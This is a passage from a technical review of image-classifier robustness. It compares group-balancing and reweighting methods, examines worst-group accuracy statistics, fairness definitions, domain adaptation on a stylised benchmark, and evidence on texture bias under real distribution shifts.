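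*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why this can work. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training images contradict the shortcut, and the first network follows the shortcut 98 percent of the time. It misclassifies 490 of those 500 images and 190 of the other 9,500. Minority images make up 5 percent of the data but 72 percent of the network's errors.

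The number of repeats also matters. When minority groups have a tenth as many images as the dominant ones (μ = 0.1), repeating each minority image ten times would make the groups equal in size. Mussard and colleagues limited JTT to 4, 20, 50 or 100 repeats. Even with a perfect list of minority images, 4 repeats would leave those groups at less than half the size of the dominant ones, and 20 or more would make them at least twice as large.

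Four of the methods only balance the data. SUBY and SUBG discard images at random until every class (Y) or every group (G) is as small as the smallest one. RWY and RWG keep all the images but draw them so that each class or group appears equally often on average.

On Waterbirds, SUBG keeps 56 images per group, or 224 of 4,795. RWG draws each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. SUBY keeps 1,113 birds of each class, and the background still matches the bird in 95 percent of them. Balancing the classes therefore leaves the shortcut as useful as before. It also does so in SMA, where every class has the same share of its images in its dominant style. Class balancing can still help a small group that belongs to a small class, such as the blond men in CelebA.

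Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) looks for the weights θ that solve:

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g, and the q_g are non-negative weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the program gradually raises the weights of high-loss groups during training.

The last column of the table gives the average worst-group accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues found on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of text.

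| Method | Change to ordinary training | Needs group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ERM | None | No | 73.5% |
| JTT | Repeats the errors of a briefly trained network | No | 74.1% |
| SUBY | Discards images to equalise the classes | No | 69.6% |
| RWY | Draws equally often from each class | No | 76.2% |
| SUBG | Discards images to equalise the groups | Yes | 78.8% |
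| RWG | Draws equally often from each group | Yes | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | Gives most weight to the groups with the highest loss | Yes | 80.5% |

Idrissi and colleagues, like Mussard and colleagues, used group labels to choose the final model for every method. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

They concluded that simple balancing is competitive with more complicated methods. Group DRO's lead comes from one of the text datasets, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0 percent and SUBG scored 68.9. On the other three datasets, SUBG averaged 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3. SUBG was also much faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

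The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction, but only 7 percent of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that SUBG discards too much of this data to remove a mild correlation, and that simple balancing may be enough only when the shortcut applies to most of the data.

SUBG and RWG give every group the same total weight, but they can produce different classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly and trains for long enough without regularisation, its boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting examples, as RWG does, then has no effect, while discarding some, as SUBG does, can move the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, which penalises large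 weights, RWG lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy and SUBG lost 1.5.

### The comparison on SMA

Mussard and colleagues used eight of the twelve stylised datasets. In each run, they trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, for 20 passes through the data. For each method, they tried 15 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, then retrained the model five times with the best combination.

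The experiments covered 2, 4, 8 and 12 classes with a minority fraction (μ) of 10 percent, and two classes with minority fractions of 5, 10 and 20 percent. One combination appears in both sets, so there are six in total, with 840 training runs per dataset.

With two classes and μ at 5 percent, SUBG had the highest worst-group accuracy on six of the eight datasets, often by a wide margin. A classifier could reach 95 percent training accuracy using style alone, so it makes sense that removing the link between style and class helped. With μ at 20 percent, the methods performed about equally well.

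SUBG achieved this with very little data. With half the bird photographs in the training set, a minority group at μ = 0.05 has about six images, so SUBG would train on roughly 24. A network can hardly learn to recognise birds from 24 pictures, so most of what it needed must have come from ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues had similarly argued that either the older benchmarks' tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data.

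Group DRO did best on the dogs and on one of the plant-disease datasets, but SUBG overtook it there with eight classes. This does not fit the suggestion that group DRO has the advantage when the shortcut is mild, because style alone predicts the label much less accurately with eight classes than with two. Mussard and colleagues think that group DRO gives too much weight to small, noisy groups. Another possible reason is that SUBG keeps more data per class as the number of classes, K, rises. If the smallest group has m images, SUBG keeps Km images per class, which is four times as many with eight classes as with two.

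With twelve classes, none of the methods that train without group labels significantly outperformed ERM on any of the eight datasets.

### Did diversity make the classifiers fairer?

Mussard and colleagues conclude from the last result that greater diversity improves fairness. They suggest that a network trained on more classes and styles generalises better and relies less on spurious correlations.

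The result shows only that ERM caught up with the other methods, which could happen because ERM improved or the others got worse. On the texture and aeroplane datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or close to it as K increased. Methods that each fail completely on some group are all unfair, even though they have equal worst-group accuracy.

The shortcut also weakened as K rose, so the other methods had less to correct. Training accuracy from style alone fell from 91 percent to 48 percent. Each class had nearly twice as many training images with K = 12 as with K = 2. ERM may have benefited from the extra images, the weaker shortcut or the variety of styles, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

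As a control, a researcher could train ERM for each K on a second set of the same size in which all groups are equally large. If the worst group scored 60 percent after skewed training and 62 percent after balanced training, most of the errors would have causes other than the link between style and class. If balanced training gave 85 percent, the link would still matter a great deal, even if the seven methods had similar scores.

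There is better evidence that varied training images can help every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. RandAugment, which applies random distortions to training images, was the only method to do at least as well as carefully tuned ERM for both the better- and worse-performing groups on all seven. The gains were mostly small, and on some datasets the gap between groups widened slightly because the better-performing group gained more.

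### The lowest of many scores

Worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the classifier treats them all alike, just as the lowest of 144 dice rolls is much more likely to be a one than the lowest of four.

Mussard and colleagues describe the effect with this formula, in which m is the mean accuracy of the groups and σ their standard deviation:

E[worst-group accuracy] = m − σ · √(2 ln K²)

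They state the formula for any independent accuracies with the same mean and spread, but it is an approximation for normally distributed values and is most accurate when there are very many of them. For four normal draws, the formula puts the lowest 1.67σ below the mean, but the true figure is 1.03σ. The table compares the two for a mean of 85 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points.

| K | Groups | Worst group, by the formula | Worst group, true value for normal draws |
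|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 64 | 70.6% | 73.3% |
| 12 | 144 | 69.2% | 71.8% |

The formula overstates the drop throughout, but it correctly predicts that the worst group loses several points of accuracy between K = 2 and K = 12 while the typical group stays the same.

A standard deviation of 5 points is realistic, because small test groups produce that much variation by chance. The texture dataset has 120 photographs per class, so using 30 percent for testing gives 36 test images per group. If the true accuracy is 85 percent, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 36), or about 6 points. The worst of 144 equally accurate groups would score about 69 percent.

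But real groups are not independent. SMA contains the same photographs in every style, and a bird half hidden by a branch is probably hard to recognise in all of them. This should make the chance effect somewhat smaller than in the table.

Chance can't easily explain scores of zero. Even if every texture group had a true accuracy of only 20 percent, the probability that at least one of the 144 groups would score 0 out of 36 would be about 5 percent. A classifier with a score of zero therefore probably has a group that it handles very badly.

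Scores don't always fall as K rises. In a later experiment with SUBG, worst-group accuracy on the aeroplanes rose from around 53 percent with two classes to around 72 percent with four, then fell to around 21 percent with eight. Besides the number of groups, the particular classes drawn and the larger amount of data that SUBG keeps evidently matter.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the same statistical problem for groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every common measure of unequal performance they tested, including the difference between the best and worst groups, came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. For the variance between groups, they give an exact correction:

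true variance = expected observed variance − average sampling variance

If the texture groups' accuracies had a standard deviation of 7 points, for example, the observed variance would be 49. Subtracting a sampling variance of 36 leaves 13, so the true standard deviation would be about 3.6 points, roughly half the observed value. Using census data, Lum and colleagues found apparently clear differences between racial and age groups in how often a classifier recognised high earners. After their correction, they could no longer rule out that the groups had equal rates.

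Applying the same correction to SMA's group accuracies would show how much the groups really differ, though not which group is worst.

### Choosing a model by its three worst groups

A noisy minimum is also a problem before the final test, because researchers use worst-group accuracy to choose the training settings. Suppose the three lowest-scoring groups get 0, 5 and 10 percent under one setting and 0, 55 and 60 percent under another. Worst-group accuracy is zero under both, so researchers relying on it would have no reason to prefer the second.

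Mussard and colleagues therefore propose Top-M worst-group accuracy, the average over the M groups with the lowest accuracy:

Top-M = (1/M) · (Acc₍₁₎ + Acc₍₂₎ + … + Acc₍M₎)

Here Acc₍₁₎ is the lowest accuracy, Acc₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. With M = 3, the two settings score 5 and 38 percent. The researchers use this measure only to choose the settings and still report ordinary worst-group accuracy on the test set.

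The idea was tested with SUBG on six datasets, using ten random selections of classes and styles for each. The table shows the mean test results for K = 8, with their standard errors.

| Dataset | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by Top-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds | 85.3 ± 3.4 | 84.2 ± 3.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
| Plants (PLT_NET) | 64.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| Aerial images (RESISC) | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 1.2 |
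| Dogs | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 34.3 ± 1.4 |
| Aeroplanes | 19.8 ± 2.1 | 21.5 ± 1.1 | 22.7 ± 2.3 |
| Textures | 5.4 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |

Top-3 selection gave the best mean on five of the six datasets. Its gains over worst-group selection are clearly larger than the standard errors would explain only on birds and plants. Its result on birds also has a much smaller standard error, which suggests that the other two criteria sometimes chose a very poor setting and Top-3 did not.

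On four of the datasets, choosing models by average accuracy led to better worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself. So with this many groups, worst-group accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing models, even when researchers want to improve it.

The advantage did not appear consistently with fewer groups. Mussard and colleagues report that Top-3 selection is better from K = 4 upwards, which is true of the textures they use as their main example. But at K = 4, each of the three criteria was best on two of the six datasets. They tested only SUBG this way, so it is unknown whether group DRO or ERM would also benefit.

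Garg and colleagues allow for the same noise with a tolerance. Their method adds layers to a tree-shaped classifier and stops when accuracy in the worst of its inferred groups falls below the best level so far by more than the tolerance. The tolerance is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is that best accuracy and n is the number of validation images in the worst group. An SMA texture group has about 24 validation images. If p were 60 percent, the tolerance would be almost 20 points, and many of the settings researchers compare could be practically indistinguishable.

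### How stable is the ranking of methods?

Recent studies on CelebA show how much results depend on the way researchers choose their models. The table adds figures from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and from *SAGE* (2026), which generates extra training images for neglected groups.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
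|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |
| Park and colleagues | 62.6% | | 89.0% |
| Garg and colleagues | | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| *SAGE* | 44.6% | 40.6% | 88.9% |

Group DRO stays within three points, while ERM and JTT each vary by 35 points or more. In *SAGE*, ERM and JTT use no group labels, even for choosing the model, and JTT then does worse than ERM. This makes the finding that ERM catches up at K = 12 harder to apply in practice, because Mussard and colleagues also used group labels to choose ERM's settings.

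In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested methods under harsher conditions, with little data and the same strong correlation in the training and validation sets. They had too few minority images for validation to choose settings reliably. Methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions generally outperformed group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method. It alters images just enough to change the classifier's answer and adds them to the training data.

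Mussard and colleagues did not include DFR or the explanation-based methods, so SUBG's success on SMA is only relative to older methods. DFR would be a particularly interesting addition because it also relies on balanced groups but can first learn its features from all the images, whereas SUBG discards most of them from the start.

The best method also changes with the dataset. In the results Park and colleagues list, PDE reached 90.3 percent on Waterbirds, above ERM's 69.1. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, PDE scored 78.1 percent, below ERM's 82.6. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. By that standard, SMA is most relevant to problems with many groups and a nuisance factor that changes the whole image.

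### Can style stand in for race or gender?

Mussard and colleagues present their comparison as a study of group fairness, which usually concerns groups of people. They argue that data on race, gender and similar attributes are hard to obtain because of privacy and ethical limits, and that existing benchmarks have too few groups. Hiring tools and loan screening may treat many minorities badly at once. Researchers can study such cases without using anyone's personal data if they substitute style for these attributes.

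They also accept that styles do not capture the complexity of such attributes, which often affect outcomes indirectly through other features. They say that SMA is meant for benchmarking, not for drawing other scientific conclusions.

The case is reasonable for one specific question: whether a training method stops a network from using an irrelevant feature that predicts the label. Anything beyond that depends on what "fair" means, and worst-group accuracy is only one definition. Tan and colleagues define equalised odds by this condition, for every class y and any two values a and a′ of the sensitive attribute A:

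P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a′)

Ŷ is the classifier's answer. If A is the style, each side of the equation is the accuracy in one of SMA's groups. The condition then requires a classifier to recognise ducks equally well in every style, and likewise gulls, though it may recognise gulls better than ducks.

This condition can favour a different classifier than worst-group accuracy does. Suppose one classifier scores 70 percent on ducks and 95 percent on gulls, whatever the style. Another scores 95 percent on both birds in the autumn style and 75 percent on both in the thunderstorm style. The first classifier meets the condition but has the lower worst-group accuracy, 70 percent against 75, because it does poorly on ducks in every style. Since a single difficult class can determine worst-group accuracy, researchers who want to know whether SMA's classifiers depend on style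 should also compare styles within each class.

Even a classifier that gets everything wrong satisfies equalised odds. Tan and colleagues add a "no harm" requirement that no group may do worse than it does under ordinary training. Equal opportunity is looser and applies only to the favourable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval whatever their group. SMA has no obvious favourable outcome, because being labelled a duck is no better or worse than being labelled a gull.

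Mussard and colleagues note that these measures would need methods designed to optimise them, and that requiring equality across many small groups adds more statistical noise.

Tan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that success on artificial groups carries over to people. Six of their datasets record gender, race, age or skin type, and the seventh is Waterbirds. Many methods improved both overall accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but fewer did so on the other six. On Waterbirds, DFR raised accuracy for the worse of the two backgrounds from 84.2 to 89.1 percent, but when the task was to recognise wavy hair in CelebA, it left accuracy for the worse-served gender at 83.8 percent. They suspect that spurious correlations are easier to remove than social disparities, and advise caution in using datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness. One artificial dataset is weak evidence for a general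 rule, and they did not test SMA, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who claims that SMA's rankings apply to people.

The difficulty arises partly because sensitive attributes are tied to an image's content in a way that style is not. Style transfer can redraw the same duck in any style, but no one can photograph the same patient with a different skin type and medical history. Older patients are also more likely to have skin cancer, so a classifier that ignored age could become less accurate for everyone. In SMA, a classifier that can recognise the object loses no accuracy by ignoring style.

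The labels in SMA also differ from those a hiring tool might learn from. A photograph labelled "wood duck" shows a wood duck in every style, so an error is always the classifier's. The hiring tool's labels might be past decisions in which managers turned down qualified applicants from some groups. A tool that reproduced those decisions perfectly would score 100 percent in every group and still be unfair. No experiment on SMA can detect this kind of unfairness, because SMA's labels do not depend on the style.

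## Do results on stylised shifts carry over to new styles and real shifts?

A network that recognises birds in a cloud style may fail on the same birds in the style of Chinese painting. Mussard and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose when the style changes, and how much they recover through unsupervised domain adaptation. In this method, the network trains on labelled images in one style (the source) and unlabelled images in another (the target), then classifies other images in the target style.

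### Adapting to a new style

They compared three adaptation methods, all of which try to make the network's internal features alike for the two styles:

- **DANN** adds a second classifier, which learns to tell the two styles apart from the features. The main network trains to label the source images correctly and also to make this second classifier fail, which pushes information about style out of the features.
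- **CDAN** does the same, but the second classifier also receives the network's class predictions. The method can then align ducks with ducks and gulls with gulls, instead of only matching the two sets of images as a whole.
- **DeepJDOT** uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. A match is cheap when the two images have similar features and the network's prediction for the target image agrees with the source image's label. Training then lowers the cost of the best matching.

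Each experiment started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Mussard and colleagues drew 25 source–target pairs of styles at random and used the same pairs on five datasets. The table gives the mean accuracy on target images, with the standard error over the 25 pairs for the first and last methods.

| Dataset | No adaptation | DeepJDOT | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds | 77.2 ± 2.0 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 92.2 ± 0.5 |
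| Dogs | 65.2 ± 2.7 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 80.3 ± 1.1 |
| Sports | 58.4 ± 2.7 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 78.4 ± 1.3 |
| Aeroplanes | 66.5 ± 3.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 79.3 ± 0.6 |
| Plant diseases | 31.3 ± 1.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 42.7 ± 1.4 |

Every method helped, by 11 to 20 points on average. Mussard and colleagues write that CDAN was best on all five datasets, but DANN was slightly ahead on plant diseases.

Results for individual style pairs vary widely around the averages. On the hardest bird pair, from arts and crafts to dawn, CDAN raised accuracy from 40.2 to 86.9 percent. At the other extreme, accuracy from analytical art to autumn leaves was 88.5 percent without adaptation. Adaptation can also lower accuracy. DeepJDOT reduced it from 76.6 to 58.1 percent for one pair of styles in the sports dataset.

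The shift from arts and crafts to dawn was the hardest of the 25 on four datasets and the second hardest on the fifth. Evidently, much of the difficulty comes from the styles, regardless of the objects. It is unclear which of the two styles makes this shift hard, because none of the other 24 shifts has arts and crafts as its source or dawn as its target. The 25 were drawn from the 380 ordered pairs that 20 styles allow.

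The gains from adaptation are probably larger than a hospital or a wildlife survey could expect, because the same photographs may appear in both styles. DeepJDOT could then match a photograph of a duck with the same photograph in the other style, which is not possible in any real collection.

Mussard and colleagues also ran a harder version, universal domain adaptation, in which source and target share only ten classes and each has five of its own. The network has to label images from the target's own classes as "unknown". The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the shared and unknown classes, so a network that gets 90 percent on the first and 30 percent on the second scores 45. Average scores ranged from about 55 percent on birds to 35 percent on plant diseases.

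### Smaller error bars

Mussard and colleagues report that their benchmark reduces error bars by 73 percent compared with two older collections, Office-31 and Office-Home. The error bar is the standard error of the mean:

SEM = SD / √n

SD is the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. SMA has 25 tasks per dataset and Office-31 has 6. If accuracy varied equally in both, SMA's larger number of tasks alone would make its error bar 1 − √(6/25), or 51 percent, smaller than Office-31's. The same calculation gives a 31 percent reduction relative to Office-Home, which has 12 tasks. A caption gives Office-Home 9 tasks, but its four domains make 12 ordered pairs. Averaged over both collections, the expected reduction is about 43 percent.

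The figure reaches 73 percent only if accuracy also varies about half as much between SMA's tasks. This is not clearly an advantage, since the tasks may simply be more alike, with the same photographs and classes in each. The comparison also covers only DANN and CDAN, and SMA's error bars without adaptation are about twice as large.

The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but four of the 25 share hurricane as their source, and five share the same abstract style as their target. If the accuracies on every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error would be √(1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8 times the reported one. Office-31's six tasks aren't independent either, since they are all the ordered pairs of three domains.

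Comparing methods directly on each style pair is more useful for ranking them than looking at the error bars. CDAN beat DANN on 22 of the 25 bird tasks, which is good evidence that it transfers better between these styles. Results on style pairs, however many, are not evidence about other kinds of shift.

### Real paintings and sketches

ImageNet-R is the natural comparison for Stylized-ImageNet, because people made its pictures. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly Flickr, using queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators and then graduate students removed incorrect images. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave renditions out. A related collection, ImageNet-Sketch, has drawings for all 1,000 ImageNet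 classes.

These pictures differ from photographs in more ways than AdaIN images do. A cartoonist may enlarge a cat's eyes and leave out its fur, while AdaIN keeps the cat's proportions and covers the cat and background with texture from another image. Sketches and cartoons mostly remove texture, whereas stylisation replaces it with misleading texture. The artworks in PACS differ from its photographs in the same ways.

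Stylised training carries over to these pictures to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several changes to an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Change | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Stylised training images | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
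| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Training with stylised images reduced the error on renditions by 5.4 points but raised the error on photographs by one point. A larger network reduced the error on renditions by about as much, with no loss on photographs. AugMix and DeepAugment, which use no paintings, also achieved about the same reduction on renditions, so the painted styles were not essential.

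The benefit seems to stop when a shift does not involve texture. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to identify the type of business in street photographs of shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada. When they tested these networks on shops in France, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the data-augmentation methods helped much. French shopfronts have a different architecture, which changing the texture of training images does not reproduce. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from such results that evidence supports texture bias as an explanation of failures on renditions, but that robustness involves more than texture.

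### Does one kind of robustness predict the other?

The most direct test is to evaluate many models on both stylised images and natural shifts, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, which would produce a correlation even between unrelated shifts. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness:

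ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The function β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ usually reach under the shift. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images has an effective robustness of 1.4 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure. This means its accuracy there is 1.4 points higher than is usual for standard models that, like it, have 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet, is still the better classifier.

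The next table shows how effective robustness on stylised images correlates with effective robustness on seven natural shifts. The calculation excludes standard models.

| Natural shift | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| ImageNetV2: new photographs of the same classes | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet: objects in varied scenes | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust: single video frames | 0.31 |
| YTBB-Robust: single video frames | 0.30 |
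| ImageNet-Vid-Robust: worst of several neighbouring frames | 0.44 |
| YTBB-Robust: worst of several neighbouring frames | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | −0.02 |

The highest of these correlations accounts for only 19 percent of the variation between models. Taori and colleagues found no artificial shift that predicted all the natural ones well. Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently.

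Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the wider claim that robustness to artificial changes does not transfer, and cite the gains on ImageNet-R. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because none of the seven shifts in the table replaces photographs with art. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points there, while DeepAugment had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Robustness to an artificial change seems to be a fair guide to robustness to a real change that alters the same things. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same for blur, using 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken.

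Taori and colleagues do not give the correlation that matters most here, between accuracy on stylised images and accuracy on renditions. We can estimate it from *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022), which lists the accuracy of 16 models on both. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet has a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.79 with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Adjusting for accuracy on ordinary photographs lowers these correlations to 0.35 and 0.33. With only 16 models, values that low could easily be due to chance.

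Some individual models differ sharply between the tests:

| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noisy Student (EfficientNet-L2) | 88.3% | 74.7% | 47.6% | 57.0% |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | 79.9% | 59.1% | 37.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.2% | 87.7% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 21.7% |

CLIP is the best of the 16 models on real renditions but only fourth on stylised images, where Noisy Student leads by 17 points. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network had assigned to 300 million images, with noise added during training. Feuer and colleagues suggest that Noisy Student's data augmentation may have helped it on artificial shifts, but they do not explain the contrast between the two models' results.

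There is little evidence on whether stylised tests predict results on real shifts. Both studies use Stylized-ImageNet and models from 2022 or earlier, and neither covers the comparisons of training methods that SMA is meant for. They suggest that the link is weak for photographs in general, and perhaps no stronger for art.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

Mussard and colleagues suggest differences in tissue staining as a practical counterpart to style. Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, allows a comparison with stylised images. The task is to detect tumours in small sections of slides from five hospitals, and the test slides come from a hospital that contributed no labelled training slides. A different stain changes the colour of the whole image but leaves the cells in place, much as a stylised image keeps its layout.

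But a change of stain is much milder than a change to rayonism, and hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment. AdaIN would also replace the tissue's fine texture, which may be part of the evidence for a tumour, since networks trained on tissue images use texture. Taking the style images from other hospitals' slides instead of from paintings would imitate the shift between hospitals more closely.

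Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested DANN and other adaptation methods on eight datasets with real shifts, including Camelyon17. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples, 600,030 of them from Camelyon17's test hospital. Many of the methods did no better than standard training, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and a set of satellite images. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation.

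On SMA, by contrast, DANN gained at least 11 points on every dataset. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they give a reason not to expect gains that large outside SMA. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues similarly point out that methods that succeed on the older benchmarks, in moving from photographs to sketches, may not succeed on other shifts.

### Textures in unaltered photographs

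Another approach is to look for the influence of texture in photographs that nobody has altered. In *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024), the researchers first gave a classifier computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "honeycombed", and counted how often it assigned each texture to each object class. From these counts they calculate a Texture Association Value for texture i and object j:

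TAVᵢⱼ = PTᵢⱼ · (1 − THᵢ) · POᵢⱼ · (1 − OHⱼ)

PTᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of texture i that the classifier labels as object j. POᵢⱼ is the share of all texture pictures labelled as object j that show texture i. THᵢ and OHⱼ are entropies. THᵢ is low when pictures of texture i are labelled as only a few objects, and OHⱼ is low when the pictures labelled as object j show only a few textures. Both entropies need to be scaled to run from 0 to 1, or the factors 1 − THᵢ and 1 − OHⱼ could be negative. If both shares are 0.8 and both entropies are 0.2, the value is 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

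More than 25,000 of the texture pictures received an object label with over 96 percent confidence. This is sound evidence that texture alone can produce a confident label, and it doesn't depend on style transfer or on choosing textures to suit particular objects.

Hoak and colleagues then assigned each ordinary photograph the texture whose row of association values was most similar to the classifier's output for that photograph. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy differed by up to 66 percent between images with the texture most typical of their class and images with other textures. In ImageNet-A, over 90 percent of the images had a texture not typical of their true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that misleading textures explain why networks misclassify these photographs.

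This conclusion is too strong, because the texture labels depend on the classifier's own predictions. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of an insect on a wire fence "honeycomb" with 95 percent probability. The row for honeycombed textures will then fit best, so the photograph will count as honeycombed, whatever it shows. A wrong prediction therefore tends to produce a mismatched texture. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a high rate of mismatches would be likely even if texture had caused none of the errors.

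Checking the program's texture labels against people's choices only partly helps. Ten graduate students each chose the best of four texture names for 200 photographs. They agreed with the program more than 90 percent of the time on "hairy" and "fluffy" textures but only 13 percent on "cobwebbed", where random choice would give 25 percent. Having only people label the textures, in both the correctly and the wrongly classified photographs, would remove the circularity.

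The correlation of −0.02 between results on stylised images and results on ImageNet-A is also evidence against the explanation that misleading textures cause most ImageNet-A errors. If they did, models that cope well with the foreign textures in stylised images should do better on ImageNet-A. This evidence is not decisive, because the way ImageNet-A was selected distorts comparisons between weaker and stronger models.

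### Art in the training data

A test on a new style is informative only if the style is new to the model. Paintings and drawings are mostly new to networks trained on ImageNet, but not to models trained on images from the whole web.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how common renditions are in ImageNet and in LAION-200M, a web collection of 200 million captioned images. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to do the same for whole datasets. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9 percent of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet. Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well on renditions. But at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images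 were renditions, so the model could still learn what drawings look like in general.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on about 57 million images, and varied the share of renditions in the training data. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as natural images in ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
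|---|---:|---:|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Leaving renditions out of training cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. On most of the individual rendition sets, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. Increasing the number of training images from 4 million to 57 million barely changed this ratio. The model trained on the random sample did nearly as well as the one trained on the mixture, although the sample contained fewer clear renditions, which suggests that a modest share of renditions is enough.

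Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test stylised images, but their result suggests a likely reason for CLIP's uneven scores in the earlier comparison. The web has many paintings and cartoons, but presumably far fewer photographs with the texture statistics of a randomly chosen painting. If so, CLIP's 87.7 percent on ImageNet-R partly reflects familiarity with art, and its 35.5 percent on Stylized-ImageNet is closer to a measure of its performance on unfamiliar images.

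One advantage of stylised datasets over collected art is that a researcher can make new styles after a model has finished training. SMA's existing styles are less suitable for testing a model on unseen styles, because the style pictures came from the public internet and a web-trained model may have trained on some of them.

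## Do newer kinds of model still follow texture?

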